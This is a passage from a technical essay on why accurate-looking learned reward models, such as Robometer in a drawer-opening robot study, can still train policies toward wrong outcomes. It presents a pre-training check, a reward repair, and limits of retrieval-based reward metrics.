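The failure Luo and colleagues reported in *CriticHack* is the strongest evidence against trusting an overall accuracy score. Training on Robometer made their robot more likely to open the middle drawer, as instructed, but also more likely to fail by opening the upper one. Training on the simulator's true signal raised only the success rate. The upper drawer started partly open, and they counted a wrong-drawer failure when the robot failed the task and pulled that drawer more than 20 mm further out.

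Success and wrong-drawer failures both became more common in all five training runs on Robometer. Training on RoboReward-8B, another reward model, also raised both, success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot, with 120 attempts per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, compared with 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true signal.

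The success rate alone would have looked satisfactory. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that better policy performance does not by itself show that a reward measures progress accurately.

Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good, because wrong-drawer failures made up only 72 of the starting policy's 424 failures, or 17%. The probability that a random success outscores a random failure is called the AUROC, and here it splits into two parts:

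0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914.

Robometer's AUROC is 0.539 against wrong-drawer failures and 0.914 against all other failures. If it had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the first figure would be zero, but the overall AUROC would still be about 0.76.

### Would GRA have caught it?

Luo and colleagues didn't compute GRA, but they came close. They took 3,584 recorded attempts and changed only the instruction given to Robometer. These are the average scores:

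| Drawer the robot opened | "open the middle drawer" | "open the top drawer" | "open the bottom drawer" | "pick up the cup" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | 0.679 | 0.747 | 0.761 | 0.012 |
| Top | 0.619 | 0.602 | 0.641 | 0.017 |

Robometer's scores drop sharply for the cup, so they do depend on the kind of task. But they don't reliably depend on the words that specify which drawer. Changing the instruction from "middle" to "top" failed to put the second row ahead of the first, as it should have.

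GRA compares values along the rows, where the correct instruction ranks third out of four both times. The averages don't show what happened in each attempt, but a GRA test with the other drawers as hard distractors would probably have given a poor score. With only "pick up the cup" as a distractor, the score would have been close to perfect.

Comparing instructions doesn't fix this reward. Luo and colleagues subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". The difference ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only about 19% of the time, much less often than the original score did.

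### Which outcomes grow during training

To explain why training increases both successes and wrong-drawer failures, Luo and colleagues use an idealised model. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy then makes each possible attempt more or less likely according to its reward r:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β).

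Training is gentle when β is large. An outcome then becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average for the attempts it can replace, even if other outcomes have higher rewards.

On the drawer task, any attempt can replace any other. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, so the model predicts that both successes and wrong-drawer failures will become more common. As a rough illustration, if every attempt receives its outcome's average reward and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. The measured shares were similar, at about 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-drawer failures. Real training can also create new behaviour, which the model leaves out.

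This rule also shows that a perfect GRA wouldn't have been enough. In the following invented example, the reward function recognises both drawers:

| Outcome | Share of attempts | "middle drawer" | "top drawer" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the middle drawer | 15% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Opens the top drawer | 15% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Opens neither | 70% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The correct instruction has the highest reward in each of the first two rows. The correct drawer also has the highest reward in each column, so goal-to-state retrieval is perfect too. But under "open the middle drawer", the average reward over all attempts is 0.265, well below the 0.60 for opening the top drawer. With β = 0.5, top-drawer attempts rise from 15% to 25%.

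With stronger optimisation (β = 0.02), nearly every attempt opens the middle drawer, because even a small advantage in reward now decides the outcome. Strong optimisation helps here because the correct outcome has the highest reward, but it does harm when a wrong outcome has the highest reward. In a smaller experiment by Luo and colleagues, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each producing different robot movements. Some of the sequences that opened the wrong drawer had the highest scores. Training on Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 and cut successes from 12 to 4.

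### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward function.
4. Expect trouble if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

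In their experiments, the check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

Their second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so the alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the correct cube rather than failing to stack anything. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from the second of the two positions. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks when a similar-looking decoy was in that position, but not when they swapped the cubes.

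The last column below gives the change in wrong-object failures compared with training on the true signal, in percentage points:

| Experiment | Predicted to grow? | Wrong-object failures, before → after | Difference from true signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer, Robometer | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's own training method | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
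| Drawer, different starting policy and layout, Robometer | Yes | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | No | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, similar decoy in favoured position | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, correct cube in favoured position | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, training with similar and blue decoys | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | No | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

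The check was right in all nine experiments. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training and the other two (the first and fourth rows) afterwards. This is a good record, but the experiments share two tasks and a few starting policies, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be.

The check also tracked changes in wrong-drawer failures more closely than a ranking score did. In the experiments with 24 noise sequences, the change in these failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between their average reward and the overall average, but only 0.10 with the AUROC of successes against wrong-drawer failures. A ranking score leaves out how common low-scoring attempts are, which determines how much more common a wrong outcome can become.

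The check can find a wrong outcome only if someone has thought of it beforehand. If nobody had made "opens the upper drawer" a separate category, those attempts would have been counted with the other failures. When no simulator is available, a person can label the attempts by watching videos, but they still need to know what to look for.

### Repairing the reward

The repair removes the credit the robot gets for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the program copies the simulator's state and puts every object not named in the instruction back where it started. It renders the images again and gives them to the same Robometer. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the drawer appears closed in the new images.

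On the drawer task, the repair cut the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. After training, success rose by 14.1 points, about as much as with the true signal, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. In the stacking setup where Robometer had caused the most harm, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong stacks. On the real robot, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for the original reward.

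Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, the starting policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs a simulator during training and a list of the objects each instruction names. It would be harder to apply to an instruction such as "tidy the table", which doesn't name the objects.

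### Low error without low regret

Accurate rewards can train bad policies outside robotics too. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) point out that a learned reward can have a small error on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy earns much less true return than the best one would.

Suppose, for example, that a test samples 1,000 states equally often. The true reward is 1 in the goal state and 0 in all the others. A learned reward is correct in 999 states but gives 2 instead of 0 in the other, so its average error is only 0.002. If an agent can reach any state and stay there, the best policy under the learned reward is to go to the faulty state and stay, earning no true reward there. In a long episode, the agent loses almost all the return it could have earned. Sampling more states in the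 same way would give a more precise estimate of the average error but wouldn't reduce the regret.

For language models, the standard score already compares responses to the same prompt. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher than the rejected one, with ties counting as half. If we treat the prompt as the goal and the response as the state, this is a goal-to-state comparison, which is closer than GRA to what training uses.

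Even so, accuracy predicts training results only imperfectly. Luo and colleagues cite two 2025 papers for this point, by Wen, Lou and colleagues and by Kim, Kang and colleagues. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that its accuracy score predicted performance well in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Good results in reinforcement learning required a good score but also depended on the training setup.

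This difference makes sense because best-of-N sampling doesn't change the language model, so the reward model scores the same kind of response throughout. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, and these may move away from the responses in the test. GRA is likely to have the same limitation. It should be a better guide to how well a reward function chooses among finished attempts than to how well it trains a policy that searches for new ones.

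The choice of test prompts also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by their accuracy and by how much a language model improved when trained on them. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted this improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual preferences, reports a much higher correlation with performance after training than other benchmarks have. So a weak correlation on one benchmark doesn't mean that every score that takes little compute is useless.

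The robot results of Wu and colleagues also show how much the score can depend on the test examples. The same progress reward model had an AUROC of 0.874 on a policy's attempts before reinforcement learning and 0.950 on its attempts afterward.

### When a retrieval score should predict training

GRA should be most informative when the agent receives a reward only in states like those in the test, such as a finished song or the last image of a fixed-length attempt. It should be much less informative when the agent is rewarded at every step, because the offset that GRA can't detect may then lead the agent to prefer a hallway to the goal.

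The test also has to include the mistakes the policy is likely to make. For the cabinet, this means attempts that open each drawer and instructions that name each drawer. A poor score on such a test is a good reason to inspect the reward before training with it. It doesn't prove that training will fail, since a reward that is uniformly too high for one instruction can lower GRA without changing the best policy.

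Comparing rewards by GRA is safest when they have the same design and their scores are far apart. Two sizes of the same model probably behave similarly in the states that the test leaves out. A cosine similarity and a model's probability of answering "True" may behave differently there, so the one with the higher GRA could easily be worse for training. A difference of 0.3 percentage points, like the one in Minecraft, is too small to justify choosing one reward over another.

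A tester who has a starting policy can get both GRA and the check of Luo and colleagues from one table of reward scores, with a row for each attempt and a column for each instruction. Scoring 512 attempts under four instructions takes 2,048 calls to the reward model. GRA comes from the rows for attempts that fulfil one of the instructions. The check uses the column for the instruction to be trained, which shows whether any wrong outcome scores above the attempts it competes with. If a reward passes the GRA test but fails the check, the check is the better guide to what training will do.
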